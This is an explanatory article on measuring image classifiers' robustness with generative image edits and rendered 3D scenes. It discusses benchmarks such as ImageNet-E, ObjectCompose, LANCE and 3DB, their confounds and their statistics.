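Many diffusion models also take a text. At each step they predict the noise twice, with and without the text, and exaggerate the difference:

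prediction = ε(no text) + s × (ε(text) − ε(no text))

If the model predicts 0.20 for a pixel without the text and 0.26 with it, a guidance scale of 7.5 gives 0.20 + 7.5 × 0.06 = 0.65. A higher scale makes the picture follow the text more closely. Instruction editors such as InstructPix2Pix take a photograph and a command like "make it snow". They learn from synthetic pairs of pictures that show a scene before and after an edit, and a second guidance scale controls how closely the result stays to the original. They need no mask, but without one the edit can change an animal in the photograph as well as the weather.

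### Filling a hole

Researchers first used generative models in these tests to remove part of an image without the missingness bias that black or grey fills cause. In *Explaining Image Classifiers by Counterfactual Generation* (2018), Chang, Creager and colleagues searched for the regions that most change a classifier's output when a generator refills them. In *Explaining image classifiers by removing input features using generative models*, Agarwal and Nguyen replaced the usual fills with a generator in three existing methods, including LIME and the sliding patch. They reported that the resulting explanations depended less on the methods' settings. Both studies used generators that predate today's diffusion models.

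A plausible fill, however, changes what the test measures. Suppose a classifier gives "dog" a probability of 0.95 for a photograph and 0.55 when grass replaces the dog's head. A good generator bases its fills on the rest of the picture, which still shows a dog's body, so perhaps eight out of ten fills contain a new head. The average probability is then 0.8 × 0.95 + 0.2 × 0.55 = 0.87, and the head's importance comes out as 0.08 instead of 0.40. The 0.08 correctly measures what the head adds to the information in the rest of the picture, but it is a poor measure of whether the classifier uses heads. Xiao and colleagues avoided generative fills for a related reason when they built ImageNet-9.

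### New backgrounds, sizes and positions

Li and colleagues built the *ImageNet-E* benchmark by making 11 edits to each of their animal photographs, which gave 47,872 test images. For seven common classifiers, a busier background lowered accuracy by 9.23 points on average, and shrinking the animal to 5% of the picture lowered it by 18.34. On a larger set with 919 classes, including some that weren't animals, the average drops were 12.22 and 22.21 points.

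They also checked whether the edited images still resembled ordinary ImageNet photographs. One check was to recalculate some of a network's internal averages on the test images, which usually raises accuracy when those images are out-of-distribution. For a ResNet-50 on the images with busier backgrounds, accuracy went from 79.34% to 79.33%. This is good evidence that the images as a group are not out-of-distribution for the network, but it can't show that each edit changed only what it should.

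The size edits are less convincing than the background edits, because the tool also has to fill the hole left by the erased animal. ResNet-50 lost 2.71 points when the animal was as large as the frame allowed and 21.26 at the smallest size. An enlarged animal covers most of the filled area, while a tiny one leaves it exposed, so a strange fill could explain part of the larger drop. Yin, Li and colleagues (2026) found some support for this in *Benchmarking Semantic Segmentation Models via Appearance and Geometry Attribute Editing*. They resized objects in another collection and compared scores from a detector of unfamiliar images before and after. The two sets of scores overlapped by 83.7% with the *ImageNet-E* tool and by 92.3% with their own method, which repaints a smaller area.

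The position results also reflect a change in size, because Li and colleagues moved animals that they had already shrunk to 5% of the picture. Moving the animal accounts for only about five of the 26.46 points that ResNet-50 lost in total.

A ResNet-50 trained with stylised images lost 24.23 points at the smallest size, more than the standard network did. It mistook a small sea urchin for an acorn, for example, and Li and colleagues suspect that it relied too much on shape when texture would have distinguished the two.

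Their tool makes a background busier or plainer but can't produce a particular scene. Malik, Huzaifa and colleagues (2024), in *ObjectCompose*, used text for that. One model outlines the object, another writes a caption, and a version of Stable Diffusion built for inpainting repaints everything outside the outline. These are average accuracies on 1,000 photographs:

| Background | Seven ImageNet classifiers | Seven CLIP models |
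|---|---|---|
| Original | 97.71% | 77.43% |
| Busier, made with the *ImageNet-E* tool | 95.19% | 73.31% |
| From the prompt "A picture of a" and the class name | 94.70% | 81.59% |
| From a caption of the original photograph | 91.08% | 71.49% |
| Coloured | 83.37% | 59.14% |
| Textured | 81.55% | 58.88% |
| Optimised to cause errors | 21.65% | 32.87% |

The large drops in the colour and texture rows come from the worst of several prompts. The fourth row is the closest to a sham edit, because the model redrew the background from a description of the original scene. It serves roughly the same purpose as same-class backgrounds in measuring the background gap. The ImageNet classifiers lost 6.63 points on it, almost half of the 14.34 they lost on coloured backgrounds. Malik and colleagues treat these captioned backgrounds as one more variation and do not subtract the loss on them from the other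 losses.

The choice of original photographs also exaggerates the drops in accuracy. Malik and colleagues started with photographs that an ensemble of these same seven ImageNet classifiers got right. This selection keeps images that a classifier barely gets right but few that it barely gets wrong, so even a harmless edit would lower average accuracy. CLIP's drops are easier to interpret because they did not use it to select the photographs.

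The last row differs from the others because Malik and colleagues searched for backgrounds that would make ResNet-50 fail. They adjusted the text representation and the unfinished picture until it did, and its accuracy fell to 2.0%. Such images are not a fair test of ordinary behaviour, even if their content is realistic. *Towards Desiderata-Driven Design of Visual Counterfactual Explainers* (Bender, Herrmann and colleagues, 2025) points out that a search restricted to realistic pictures can still find an adversarial example, a change that exploits a local quirk of the classifier. To reduce this risk, its method searches with a smoothed copy of the classifier, in which small quirks have less influence, and stops when the original classifier's answer changes.

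### Variants written in words

Two methods from 2023 go further and describe the whole variant in text. In *Dataset Interfaces*, Vendrow, Jain and colleagues noticed that the pictures a generator makes of a class can differ from ImageNet's, so they learned a new "word" for each class from its ImageNet photographs and used it in prompts such as "a photo of a [word] in the snow". This method creates new pictures instead of editing old ones, so there is no original to compare each picture with, and the natural control is a second set generated without "in the snow".

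LANCE (Prabhu, Yenamandra and colleagues) starts from a real photograph. A model captions it, a language model changes part of the caption, and an editing method called Prompt-to-Prompt redraws the picture to match. Prompt-to-Prompt keeps the layout roughly the same by reusing the generator's attention maps, which link each word of the old caption to places in the image. However, no mask protects the object.

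Malik and colleagues ran LANCE on their 1,000 photographs with prompts for new backgrounds. The average accuracy of the seven ImageNet classifiers fell to 85.38%, and that of the CLIP models to 59.78%. When they masked the backgrounds of both the original and edited pictures, all the models still did significantly worse on the edited ones, so much of the apparent sensitivity to backgrounds must have come from changes to the object. This check takes little work, and any study that claims to edit only a background could include it. However, these results come from the developers of a competing method, who used LANCE's default prompt for changing backgrounds.

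### A property changed in small steps

A single edit gives two points, before and after. Penzel and Denzler raise the guidance scale of an instruction editor in small steps instead, and record the classifier's output at each one. Their score, the expected property gradient magnitude, is the average steepness of the resulting curve, whether it rises or falls:

score = (1/n) Σ |slope at step i|

Suppose the probability of "cat" over five steps is 0.10, 0.12, 0.40, 0.85 and 0.90. At each middle step, the slope is half the difference between the two neighbours, which gives 0.15, 0.365 and 0.25. At each end, it is the difference from the only neighbour, which gives 0.02 and 0.05. The score is the average of the slopes' absolute values, 0.167. Using absolute values means the score also detects a response that rises and then falls back, which a comparison of only the first and last pictures would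 miss. Penzel and Denzler give the example of hair that turns from brown to grey to platinum blond, which might raise a classifier's estimate of a young person's age and then lower it.

A classifier whose output varies at random would also get a high score. To rule this out, Penzel and Denzler shuffle the outputs 10,000 times, calculate the score for each shuffled list, and test whether the real score is unusually high or low among them, at a significance level of 0.01. In the example, the average score over all possible orders is about 0.33, twice the real score, because shuffling puts very different values next to each other. The test detects whether a response is orderly rather than large, so a tiny but smooth change can pass.

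Their cat and dog networks show why this matters. These are the scores for one photograph of a light-furred dog, as the editor darkened either its fur or the background:

| Network's training images | Fur | Background |
|---|---|---|
| Both colours for both animals | 0.0099 | 0.00060 |
| Dark cats and light dogs | 0.0109 | 0.00006 |
| Dark dogs and light cats | 0.0110 | 0.00013 |

All six results are statistically significant, including a background score of 0.00006, which is far too small to matter. The fur scores are much larger, but they barely differ between the balanced network and the two networks that changed their predictions. Averaging the outputs over ten dark-furred cats gave a clearer difference, with 0.0064 for the balanced network and 0.0121 and 0.0108 for the other two.

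The size of a score also depends on the editor. Equal steps in the guidance scale do not produce equal changes in darkness, and Penzel and Denzler found that the fur of different animals began to change at different settings. It is reasonable to compare two networks on the same series of pictures, but comparing scores for fur and background is riskier because the editor may have darkened one more than the other.

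### What else the generator changes

The background edits in that study often went wrong. In one case the generator changed the cat and left the background almost untouched. In another it changed the background correctly but also replaced the dog with a different subject. For the ten-image background test, Penzel and Denzler replaced the generator with a formula that darkened or brightened the pixels towards the edges of the picture. Even that may have affected the animals, since the balanced network classified some of the dogs in the edited images as cats.

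A generative model can also fail to make the requested edit. Yin and colleagues checked changes to the colour, material and texture of objects by using CLIP to test whether the edited picture was closer to the new description than to the old one. With all their improvements switched on, 74% passed. Some of the other 26% may be CLIP's mistakes, but when an edit is missing, a classifier that keeps its original prediction looks robust to a change that was never made.

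Other errors come from associations in the generator's training data. When Yin and colleagues asked for an object to be made wooden, it could also turn brown. A generator might similarly add wrinkles when asked for grey hair, since the two often appear together in photographs. An age classifier that responded to the wrinkles would then seem to respond to the hair. Penzel and Denzler edited hair in this way and stopped at a guidance scale of 9.75 because higher values brought unwanted changes. They connect such failures to a theoretical result about causal models, which implies that even a generator that reproduces its training images perfectly may not keep the right properties fixed when one is changed. A better generator would make fewer visible mistakes but could still have this problem.

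A prompt that names the class can make an edited image easier to classify than the original. In *ObjectCompose*, CLIP's accuracy rose by about four points when the background prompt named the class. Malik and colleagues suggest that this happened because the generator uses CLIP's text encoder. The generator may also have painted surroundings typical of the class, or more of the object. The ordinary classifiers were no more accurate on these images, which favours the first explanation, although they had little room to improve.

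### Filtering the bad edits

Most filtering in *ObjectCompose* happened before any editing. Malik and colleagues started with 30,000 photographs, kept about 15,000 that had a distinct boundary between object and background, and then selected the 5,505 with the best outlines. The 82% they discarded shows how few photographs suited the method, not how often the generator failed. The filtering also limits the results to objects that stand out clearly from their surroundings.

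The benchmark by Yin and colleagues is a recent example of filtering after the edit. It tests segmentation, in which a model labels every pixel, rather than classification. The researchers reuse the labels of the original photographs, so an edit that moves an outline makes the labels wrong. They restore the original content outside the mask at every denoising step, then filter the results in two stages and select the best images by hand.

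The first stage scores whole pictures with CLIP. One of its measures checks whether the picture changed in the direction that the text describes:

ρ = (ΔI · ΔT) / (|ΔI| |ΔT|)

ΔI is the difference between CLIP's representations of the two images, and ΔT is the difference between its representations of the two texts. Their cosine similarity is 1 when they point the same way. Filtering by this score removes images where the edit is missing and many with unrelated changes, but it keeps the edits that CLIP recognises. Some of the segmentation models under test contain CLIP. In the smaller of the two collections, these kept at least 90% of their performance under changes of appearance, compared with 81% to 86% for the convolutional models. Part of that lead could come from the filter, since it selects edits using CLIP.

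The second stage uses another segmentation model to filter out bad regions. It discards a pixel if the model's loss there, a measure of its error, is more than twice or less than half the average for that class on real photographs. If the average for "horse" is 0.3, only pixels with losses between 0.15 and 0.6 remain. This removes botched edges, but also regions where a correct edit confused the model, so the benchmark may understate the harm. The lower limit, as written, could also discard many pixels that the model labels correctly, because losses are usually near zero for most pixels and high for a few.

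Yin and colleagues also ran a sham edit, reconstructing each photograph without changing its description. The score is the overlap between predicted and true areas divided by their combined area, averaged over classes. For 13 models, the average fell from 84.43% to 83.19% on one collection and from 44.58% to 43.89% on the other. They measure robustness against the reconstructed pictures instead of the originals, which the classification benchmarks above do not do:

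| Edit | Pascal-EA | COCO-EA |
|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction only | 83.19% | 43.89% |
| Colour | 80.47% | 41.92% |
| Material | 60.04% | 39.15% |
| Weather | 79.64% | 37.47% |
| Style | 76.15% | 35.59% |

They conclude that changes of material reduce every model's performance the most. This is true on Pascal-EA, but on COCO-EA the averages for weather and style are lower than the average for material. The unwanted brown of wooden objects probably explains little of the drop on Pascal-EA, since changing colour alone caused a drop of less than three points there. The sham edit cannot settle this, because it reproduces the damage from adding and removing noise but not the mistakes that appear only when the generator is given a change to make.

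## Changing a 3D scene before it is rendered

A renderer computes a picture from a complete description of a 3D scene, including its objects, materials, lights and camera. Unlike a generative editor, it doesn't fill in details that nobody specified. To test a classifier, researchers change one part of the description, such as the angle of a mug or the material of its surface, and render the scene again. They don't have to cut anything out or fill a hole, and both pictures come from the same procedure.

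### From a description to a picture

An object's shape is a mesh, a list of triangles that each have three corner points. Alcorn, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Strike (with) a Pose*, used 30 meshes with an average of 9,908 triangles. A material, as defined in Meta's *Materials and textures* (2025), sets how the surface looks, including its colour and how light interacts with it. It often includes a texture, a flat image wrapped around the mesh. Each light has a colour and a strength, and the camera has a position, a direction and an angle of view. Alcorn and colleagues write the whole process as a function:

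image = R(V, T, B, C, L)

V stands for the corner points of the mesh, T for the textures, B for the background, C for the camera and L for the lights. A controlled edit replaces one of the five, for example T with T′, and leaves the other four unchanged.

The most realistic renderers use ray tracing, which computes each pixel roughly like this:

1. Follow a line from the camera through the pixel into the scene, and find the first surface it meets.
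2. Look up the material at that point.
3. Work out how much light reaches the point, and how much of it the material sends towards the camera.
4. Repeat with several slightly different lines through the same pixel, and average the results.

Because the first step stops at the nearest surface, a leaf in front of a mug hides exactly the part of the mug behind it. The third step produces shadows, since a point gets no direct light from a lamp when an object blocks it. The fourth step blends edges by averaging the brightness of the lines through each pixel. Suppose 12 of the 16 lines through a pixel hit a mug with a brightness of 0.8 and the other four hit a wall with a brightness of 0.2. The pixel gets (12 × 0.8 + 4 × 0.2) / 16 = 0.65. The same calculation produces every outline in the picture, so the tested object has no seam that distinguishes it from the other objects.

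The light also stays correct when an object moves. A common formula for matt surfaces is

brightness = surface colour × (ambient light + direct light × cos θ)

where θ is the angle between the direction the surface faces and the direction of the lamp. In one of the settings that Alcorn and colleagues used, the ambient light was 1.0 and a direct light of 0.4 came from straight above. With a surface colour of 0.5, the roof of a bus gets 0.5 × 1.4 = 0.7 and its sides get 0.5. If the bus tips over, the side that now faces up gets 0.7. Someone who rotated a photograph of the bus would turn the light along with it.

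A scene can get its light from a panorama instead of lamps. High dynamic range images (HDRIs) cover every direction and record a far wider range of brightness than an ordinary photograph, so they preserve how much brighter the sun is than a wall. The renderer treats each part of the panorama as a distant light. A mug in a forest panorama gets greenish light from the leaves, and the forest is visible behind it. The object's light and background therefore match automatically, which they don't when researchers paste a fish onto an insect's background. PlayCanvas' *Rendering Settings* describes a game engine that also uses one image for both purposes. However, a panorama contains no surfaces, so the mug can't cast a shadow on the forest floor unless the scene includes a separate floor object.

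A sham edit is less necessary here, because the original image is also a rendering. If rendering makes every mug look slightly plastic, it affects the images from before and after the change alike, so the effect largely cancels when they are compared. It would not cancel if the plastic look made the classifier more sensitive to the change being tested.

### School buses upside down

Alcorn and colleagues tested whether a classifier that recognises an object in ordinary photographs also recognises it at other angles. They bought about 100 3D models and kept the best 30. Each belonged to an ImageNet class that might appear in traffic, and 20 were vehicles. They set each object's position and rotation with six random numbers, three for each, and rendered it on a plain background in ImageNet's average colour, because Zhu and colleagues had found that a background alone can reveal the class. They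 then ran Inception-v3 on the rendered images.

For the median object, Inception-v3 classified only 3.09% of the pictures correctly, which is the source of the often-quoted claim that classifiers fail on 97% of poses. Rendering alone doesn't explain this, because the classifier could recognise the same meshes with 83.23% accuracy when they stood upright and were turned in steps of 30°. That test slightly favoured the classifier, since it used a white background and Alcorn and colleagues chose the 30 objects partly because Inception-v3 recognised them.

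The 97% overstates the failure rate to expect on a road, where few buses are upside down. It reflects the objects' size as well as their rotation. Most of the correct answers came from objects near the camera, so many of the errors must involve objects that appeared small. Inception-v3 was far more accurate on ball-shaped objects, which look much the same from every side, so rotation clearly matters too.

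A second experiment changed one number at a time. For each object, Alcorn and colleagues took 100 poses that Inception-v3 had classified correctly and tried 100 random values of each number. The table gives medians:

| What changed | Share of new values that caused an error | Smallest change that caused one |
|---|---|---|
| Position, left or right | 42% | 2.0 pixels |
| Position, up or down | 49% | 4.5 pixels |
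| Distance from the camera | 81% | 5.4% of the object's area in the picture |
| Yaw (turning on the spot) | 69% | 10.31° |
| Pitch (tipping forwards or backwards) | 83% | 8.02° |
| Roll (tipping sideways) | 81% | 9.17° |

The last column gives the smallest change tried that caused an error, so it is close to a worst case, and other changes of the same size may not cause errors. The middle column is better evidence of how often errors occur, but it includes very large changes.

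Alcorn and colleagues conclude that Inception-v3's high-confidence failures transfer to other models, but their AlexNet result is weak evidence for this. AlexNet got 99.9% of those poses wrong, but they report elsewhere that it also got 99.67% of random poses of the same objects wrong, so it would have failed on nearly any selection. The result for YOLOv3, an object detector, is more informative. It was right on 81.03% of the poses that Inception-v3 had confidently classified correctly and on 24.50% of those that Inception-v3 had got wrong, so both models fail on many of the same poses.

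The comparison with real photographs has a similar problem. Alcorn and colleagues collected 150 photographs that Inception-v3 had misclassified and rebuilt each one with a 3D object in the same pose. When the photograph looked unusual, the classifier also got 98.3% of the renderings wrong, but it gets about 97% of random poses wrong anyway. When the photograph looked like an ordinary ImageNet picture, the classifier got about 45% of the renderings right, so the rendering was often easier to classify than the photograph. A smaller check gives better support for the renderings. Alcorn and colleagues matched 56 photographs with renderings of the same kind of object in the same pose, and the classifier gave both images the same one of its 1,000 possible labels 71.43% of the time.

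Training on strange poses helped mainly with the objects used in training. It cut AlexNet's error from 99.67% to 6.7% on those 30 objects, but only from 99.81% to 89.2% on seven new objects from the same classes.

### How a 3DB experiment works

Alcorn and colleagues varied the pose of one object on a plain background. Leclerc and colleagues at MIT and Microsoft built 3DB, which can vary many more parts of a scene, separately or together. In 2021 they argued that even careful 2D edits "tend to introduce artifacts and can lack realism", though they dropped this passage from the 2022 conference version of their paper. When they announced 3DB, they acknowledged that the cut-outs in ImageNet-9, which several of them had helped to build, still had cropping artifacts.

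An experiment has five steps:

1. Collect the 3D objects, which should belong to classes on the classifier's list, and the environments to put them in.
2. Choose the scene controls and their ranges. In one published example, the mug turns through a full circle and the zoom varies from 0.7 to 1.3.
3. Choose a search policy, which determines the combinations to render. It can go through a regular grid or draw values at random.
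4. Load the classifier.
5. Run the search and analyse the results, which 3DB can sort by object, environment or control.

The number of combinations in a grid grows quickly as controls are added. Four controls with ten values each give 10,000 combinations. A complex scene takes about 15 seconds to render, so one processor would need almost 42 hours to render them all. 3DB divides the work among many processors and reached about 100 images per second in the main experiments.

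### Controls that are 2D edits again

Not every control in 3DB changes the scene. According to 3DB's *threedb.controls.base_control*, a page of its documentation, some controls update the scene before rendering, while others alter the finished picture. The second kind can bring back the artifacts that rendering is meant to avoid:

| Control | Where it acts | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| Rotation | Scene | The renderer recalculates light, shadow and visible parts |
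| Object in front | Scene | The object gets the scene's light and can cast a shadow |
| New material | Scene | The pattern follows the surface and the light still falls on it |
| Plain background colour | Finished picture | The colour casts no light on the object |
| Noise, blur, snow, fog | Finished picture | The effect has no place in the 3D scene |

To occlude the target object, 3DB places a second mesh between it and the camera, covering 1% to 80% of the target. This is similar to pasting an elephant into a photo of a living room, but rendering leaves no cut edge. 3DB's new-material control replaces the entire material, so an object's shine may change along with its pattern.

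3DB's *Adding Custom Controls* lists 19 corruptions of the finished picture, each in five strengths. One is snow, which is layered over the whole image, so none of it settles on the object or falls behind it. The plain background is also added after rendering, by filling the transparent area around the object, according to 3DB's *threedb.controls.blender.background*. It is easier to mistake for a scene control than snow is, because it is in the same folder of the program as rotation. A red background added this way casts no red light on a white mug. According to the manual from Maxon, which makes another renderer, a background added at the end also doesn't respond to the camera's focus or appear distorted through glass.

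3DB reuses the same scene because rebuilding it for every picture would be slow, so each scene control must undo its change after rendering. If a control failed to do this, an object from one picture might remain in the next. This artifact would be easy to detect by rendering the original scene again at the end of a run and checking that the result matches the first picture.

### Backgrounds that also light the object

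Leclerc and colleagues ran their published experiments on ResNet-18, which is smaller than ResNet-50 and has 69.8% accuracy on ImageNet. Researchers have since tested newer models on rendered images. For example, *Evaluating the Robustness of Vision Foundation Models on an ImageNet Class-Subset* (Leinberger, 2026) tests CLIP and DINOv2.

They began by rendering objects from 16 classes in easy poses on a white background. They considered the network's accuracy on these renders reasonable, but it varied widely between objects. The network recognised the lemon and the baseball 100% of the time and the banana 96.8% of the time. It recognised the bowl only 17.5% of the time, compared with 84% for ImageNet's photographs of bowls, and the mug only 13.4% of the time, compared with 42% for photographs of mugs. Most of their detailed experiments use this mug, so the results describe the network's behaviour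 on an object it rarely recognised even under easy conditions.

The main background test used objects from all 16 classes, placed in 20 panoramas at random positions, angles and sizes. Average accuracy was five times as high in a panorama called "factory yard" as in one called "gray pier". The choice of background affected the classification of oranges and lemons much more than that of tennis balls.

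They then put the mug into 408 panoramas. The network recognised it best in panoramas with tags such as "skies", "field" and "mountain", and worst in those with tags such as "indoor", "city" and "building". This is the opposite of what would be expected if the network used typical surroundings as a clue. Leclerc and colleagues attribute the result to busy backgrounds interfering with recognition. They measured complexity with a filter that gives high values wherever neighbouring pixels differ sharply, and averaged the result over the image, so a clear sky scores close to zero and a cluttered room scores high. Accuracy fell as this score rose. Li and colleagues found a similar result with the busier backgrounds of *ImageNet-E*.

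Busy backgrounds can also mislead the network toward particular objects. Its second most frequent answer for the mug was "birdhouse" by the pond and "traffic light" on the sidewalk, although neither scene contained the object named. So context can affect the network's answers even if the right background gives it little help.

The fall in accuracy is weaker evidence about complexity than the word "control" suggests, because the 408 panoramas also differ in other ways, including the light. A mug in a field is lit by open sky and perhaps direct sun, while a mug in a room is lit by windows and lamps. Matching the light to the background removes an artifact of pasting, but it also means that the two change together. The result is therefore a correlation across existing scenes, with the same difficulty as sorting ordinary photographs by background. The researchers could use the renderer to separate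 the two factors by blurring the visible background in steps while still lighting the mug with the sharp panorama, so that only the complexity of the background changes.

Researchers can also use 3DB to test whether the effects of two changes add together, as they have to assume when they subtract the effect of a sham edit. Leclerc and colleagues rendered an orange with different combinations of zoom and background. The network was generally very accurate at a zoom of 2, but the same zoom made it fail in one sunlit mountain panorama. They could have missed this combination if they had tested several zooms on only one background and several backgrounds at only one zoom.

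Spherical objects serve as a control in the rotation experiments, because turning a tennis ball involves the same procedure as turning a drill but hardly changes the picture. Leclerc and colleagues found that accuracy fell as objects turned or tilted away from common views, except for the spherical ones. This is good evidence that the unusual views caused the errors, because any general side effect of rotating objects in the software should have affected the balls too.

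### Animal skin on household objects

To repeat the texture experiments of Geirhos and colleagues, Leclerc and colleagues replaced the surfaces of household objects with seven animal skins, including cow, elephant, crocodile and zebra. Style transfer also repaints the background, but in a rendered scene, elephant skin applied to a mug stops at the mug's edge and leaves the room behind it unchanged. The mug's outline isn't distorted either, because the mesh doesn't change.

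The number of objects is unclear. The earlier version and the conference version both give eight 3D models and 56 combinations of object and skin, but the conference version's footnote lists ten objects (mug, helmet, hammer, strawberry, teapot, pitcher, bowl, lemon, banana and spatula), which would make 70 combinations.

The new skins reduced ResNet-18's accuracy from 100% to between 5% and 10% on the pictures it had classified correctly with the original surface. Selecting only those pictures exaggerates the drop, as does the selection of photographs for *ObjectCompose*, but is unlikely to explain such a large one.

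The drop shows that the network needs something about the usual surface, but only the wrong answers can show whether it classifies the new one as an animal. Leclerc and colleagues report that predictions usually matched the texture better than the shape. With zebra skin, the network consistently labelled the mug as a zebra. With crocodile skin, it sometimes answered with another reptile, such as a turtle, and sometimes with something unrelated, such as a trash can. For the pitcher, however, the most common answer across all the skins was "vase", which fits its shape. Leclerc and colleagues suggest that vases in ImageNet have such varied surfaces that the network had to learn their shape.

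A mug labelled "trash can" counts as an error but isn't a choice of texture over shape, so the drop in accuracy can't be compared with a shape bias score. A closer comparison is the 4% of answers that matched the shape when Kim and colleagues allowed all of ImageNet's labels on the cue-conflict images. The 3DB result of 5% to 10% is similarly low, even though the new texture covers only the object. This supports the view that an object's usual surface matters a great deal to these networks, and it means a textured background can't explain these failures.

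A test with plain grey paint would have been useful. If the grey paint reduced accuracy as much as the zebra skin did, the loss of the normal surface would be enough to explain the errors. Any further drop in accuracy with zebra skin would come from the stripes.

### What is in the mug

When 3DB renders a picture, it can also record which point on the object's surface appears at each pixel. Leclerc and colleagues used this to calculate an accuracy for every point:

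accuracy at a point = correct pictures in which it is visible / all pictures in which it is visible

In an invented example, a point inside the mug is visible in 40 pictures and the network gets 10 of them right, for an accuracy of 25%. A point on the bottom rim is visible in 50 pictures and the network gets 35 right, for an accuracy of 70%. Painting these values onto the mesh makes a heat map. It resembles the maps made by sliding a grey square over an image, but nothing covers the object, so no fill colour can affect the result.

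In the map for the mug, accuracy was lower when the side opposite the handle was visible, higher when the bottom rim was visible, and lowest when the inside was visible. These differences don't identify a cause, because the camera's position determines which parts are visible. For example, the inside is visible only from above, and a high viewpoint may itself reduce accuracy. Leclerc and colleagues checked ImageNet's validation photographs and found that the network was also less accurate on mugs whose handle wasn't visible and on mugs seen from higher up.

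For the inside of the mug, the researchers tested whether the network relies on coffee, since ImageNet's mugs usually contain it. They wrote a control that fills the mug with any mixture of water, milk and coffee, and rendered the mug from viewpoints that show the liquid. This edit would be difficult in a photograph because the liquid has to meet the wall of the mug along the right curve and reflect the room. One researcher went from the idea to the result in less than a day.

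From 79.3% of the viewpoints, at least one mixture of liquids changed the network's prediction. The pattern of answers is more convincing than this percentage, because one different answer was enough to count a viewpoint and the network was unsure about this mug anyway. "Coffee mug" was most likely when the mug contained coffee. More water shifted the answers towards "bucket", and more milk shifted them towards "cup" or "pill bottle".

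Leclerc and colleagues conclude that the network is sensitive to context, in this case the contents of the mug. It certainly responds to the liquid, since the camera and the mug can stay the same while only the liquid changes. It is less certain that the network responds to coffee specifically, because coffee is also the darkest of the three liquids, and a dark oval inside a rim may make the opening easier to see. Testing a mug of blue ink would help distinguish these explanations. Some of the changed answers also matter less than others, since "cup" is hardly a mistake for a mug of milk.

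### Rebuilding the scenes in a real room

All of these results could be specific to rendered images. To check, Leclerc and colleagues made a 3D model of a real studio and collected eight objects that they had both as physical copies and as meshes. Some meshes came from an existing collection, and the researchers scanned the rest. They adjusted the surfaces by hand, because a scanner can't capture how metallic or reflective an object is and tends to record reflections as part of its colour.

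The test went as follows:

1. Render each object in the model of the room, in many realistic positions and orientations, and classify the pictures with ResNet-18.
2. For each object, choose five renderings that the network classified correctly and five that it got wrong.
3. Put the real object in the same place in the real room. A phone app showed the rendering as a transparent layer over the camera view, so that the researchers could line the two up.
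4. Photograph the object and classify the photograph with the same network.

For 68 of the 80 photographs (85%), the network was either right on both the photograph and the rendering or wrong on both.

How good this is depends on what chance would give. Suppose the photographs' results had nothing to do with the renderings, and the network classified a share q of the photographs correctly. Half of the renderings were correct, and a share q of their photographs would agree with them. The other half were wrong, and a share 1 − q of their photographs would agree. The expected agreement is

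½ × q + ½ × (1 − q) = ½

The q cancels, so the baseline is 50% whatever the network's accuracy on real photographs. Without the balanced choice, if the network got 90% of the renderings and 90% of the photographs right, with no connection between them, the agreement would be 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82%, and a result of 85% would be little evidence of a connection. The high figures that Alcorn and colleagues found for failures in strange poses have this weakness.

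Each object also has five renderings that were classified correctly and five that were classified incorrectly. If ResNet-18 recognised every photograph of the mug and none of the hammer, agreement would therefore still be 50% for both objects. Agreement of 85% can't come only from predicting which objects are easy, so the renderings must also predict, to some extent, which positions and angles are difficult for a given object. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, the result is (0.85 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.70.

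With 80 photographs, the statistical uncertainty range is roughly 76% to 91%. It is somewhat wider in practice because there were only eight objects, but even the lower end is well above 50%. Results were more reliable for the bowl, the mug and the sandal than for metal objects such as the hammer and the drill. Leclerc and colleagues suggest that more precise materials might improve the match.

The test compared only whether each answer was right, so a rendering and a photograph counted as agreeing even if the network gave them different wrong labels. It also varied only the position and orientation of ordinary objects in one room, so it supports the rotation results well but doesn't directly test the results for animal skin, liquids or the 408 panoramas. Some of those would be easy to check in the same way, for example by photographing a mug with coffee, milk or water in it.

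## What rendered scenes leave unsolved

Leclerc and colleagues checked their studio renderings against matching photographs and found 85% agreement. Most experiments with rendered scenes have no such photographs, so it is unknown how much a model's behaviour differs between renderings and photographs of the same scene (the simulation-to-reality gap).

A cruder comparison needs no studio. Here are ResNet-18's accuracies on eight of the 16 classes from the white-background test, including the bowl and the mug that it rarely recognised, and on ImageNet's photographs of the same classes:

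| Class | Renderings | ImageNet photographs |
|---|---|---|
| Baseball | 100.0% | 66% |
| Lemon | 100.0% | 76% |
| Banana | 96.8% | 82% |
| Golf ball | 95.0% | 82% |
| Hammer | 65.6% | 54% |
| Drill | 63.3% | 40% |
| Bowl | 17.5% | 84% |
| Mug | 13.4% | 42% |

The close averages, 69% and 66%, obscure two large failures. The other six objects did better than their photographs, as one would expect, since the photographs include clutter and awkward angles.

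The mug's low score could come from the rendering or from the mug, since ImageNet's photographs show many different mugs and the renderings show only one. The studio test suggests that the mug itself is the cause, because renderings of the mug and the bowl agreed with their photographs better than renderings of metal objects did. The hammer and the drill scored higher than their classes did in photographs, yet they were among the objects that agreed least in the studio. A plausible accuracy score is therefore poor evidence that a rendering is faithful. Metal is hard to render because it reflects its surroundings, including parts of the room behind the camera, so a mistake anywhere in the 3D room can show up on the hammer. With only ten photographs per object, though, the differences between objects are uncertain.

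### One mug or many

A single 3D model can show that a classifier fails on a recognisable mug, and how its answers change when that mug turns or fills with coffee. It can't show how often the classifier fails on mugs in general, however many pictures the researchers render. If they use m meshes with n pictures of each, the standard error of the average accuracy is roughly

√(B² / m + W² / (mn))

B is the standard deviation of accuracy across meshes, and W is the standard deviation of single answers for one mesh, counting a right answer as 100 and a wrong one as 0. Suppose B is 20 points and W is 50. With 5,000 pictures of one mug mesh, the standard error is √(400 + 0.5), or about 20 points. With 100 pictures of each of five mug meshes, a tenth as many pictures in total, it is √(80 + 5), or about 9 points.

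### Correct light on an unlikely object

Rendering makes the light, shadows and perspective in a picture physically consistent, but it doesn't make the content plausible. A rendered mug with zebra skin has correct highlights and casts a correct shadow, but it is unlike anything in the training photographs. If a classifier fails on it, the classifier may depend on the usual surface of mugs, or it may respond badly to such a strange object.

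Leinberger, in his master's thesis, came close to the test with plain grey paint that was missing from the 3DB experiment. He gave 3D objects new materials and classified 160 pictures for each material. These are some of his results for ResNet-50 and the large version of DINOv2:

| Material | ResNet-50 | DINOv2-L |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 18.8% | 43.8% |
| Wood | 6.3% | 41.9% |
| Titanium | 9.4% | 27.5% |
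| Camouflage | 3.1% | 34.4% |
| Glass | 3.1% | 22.5% |

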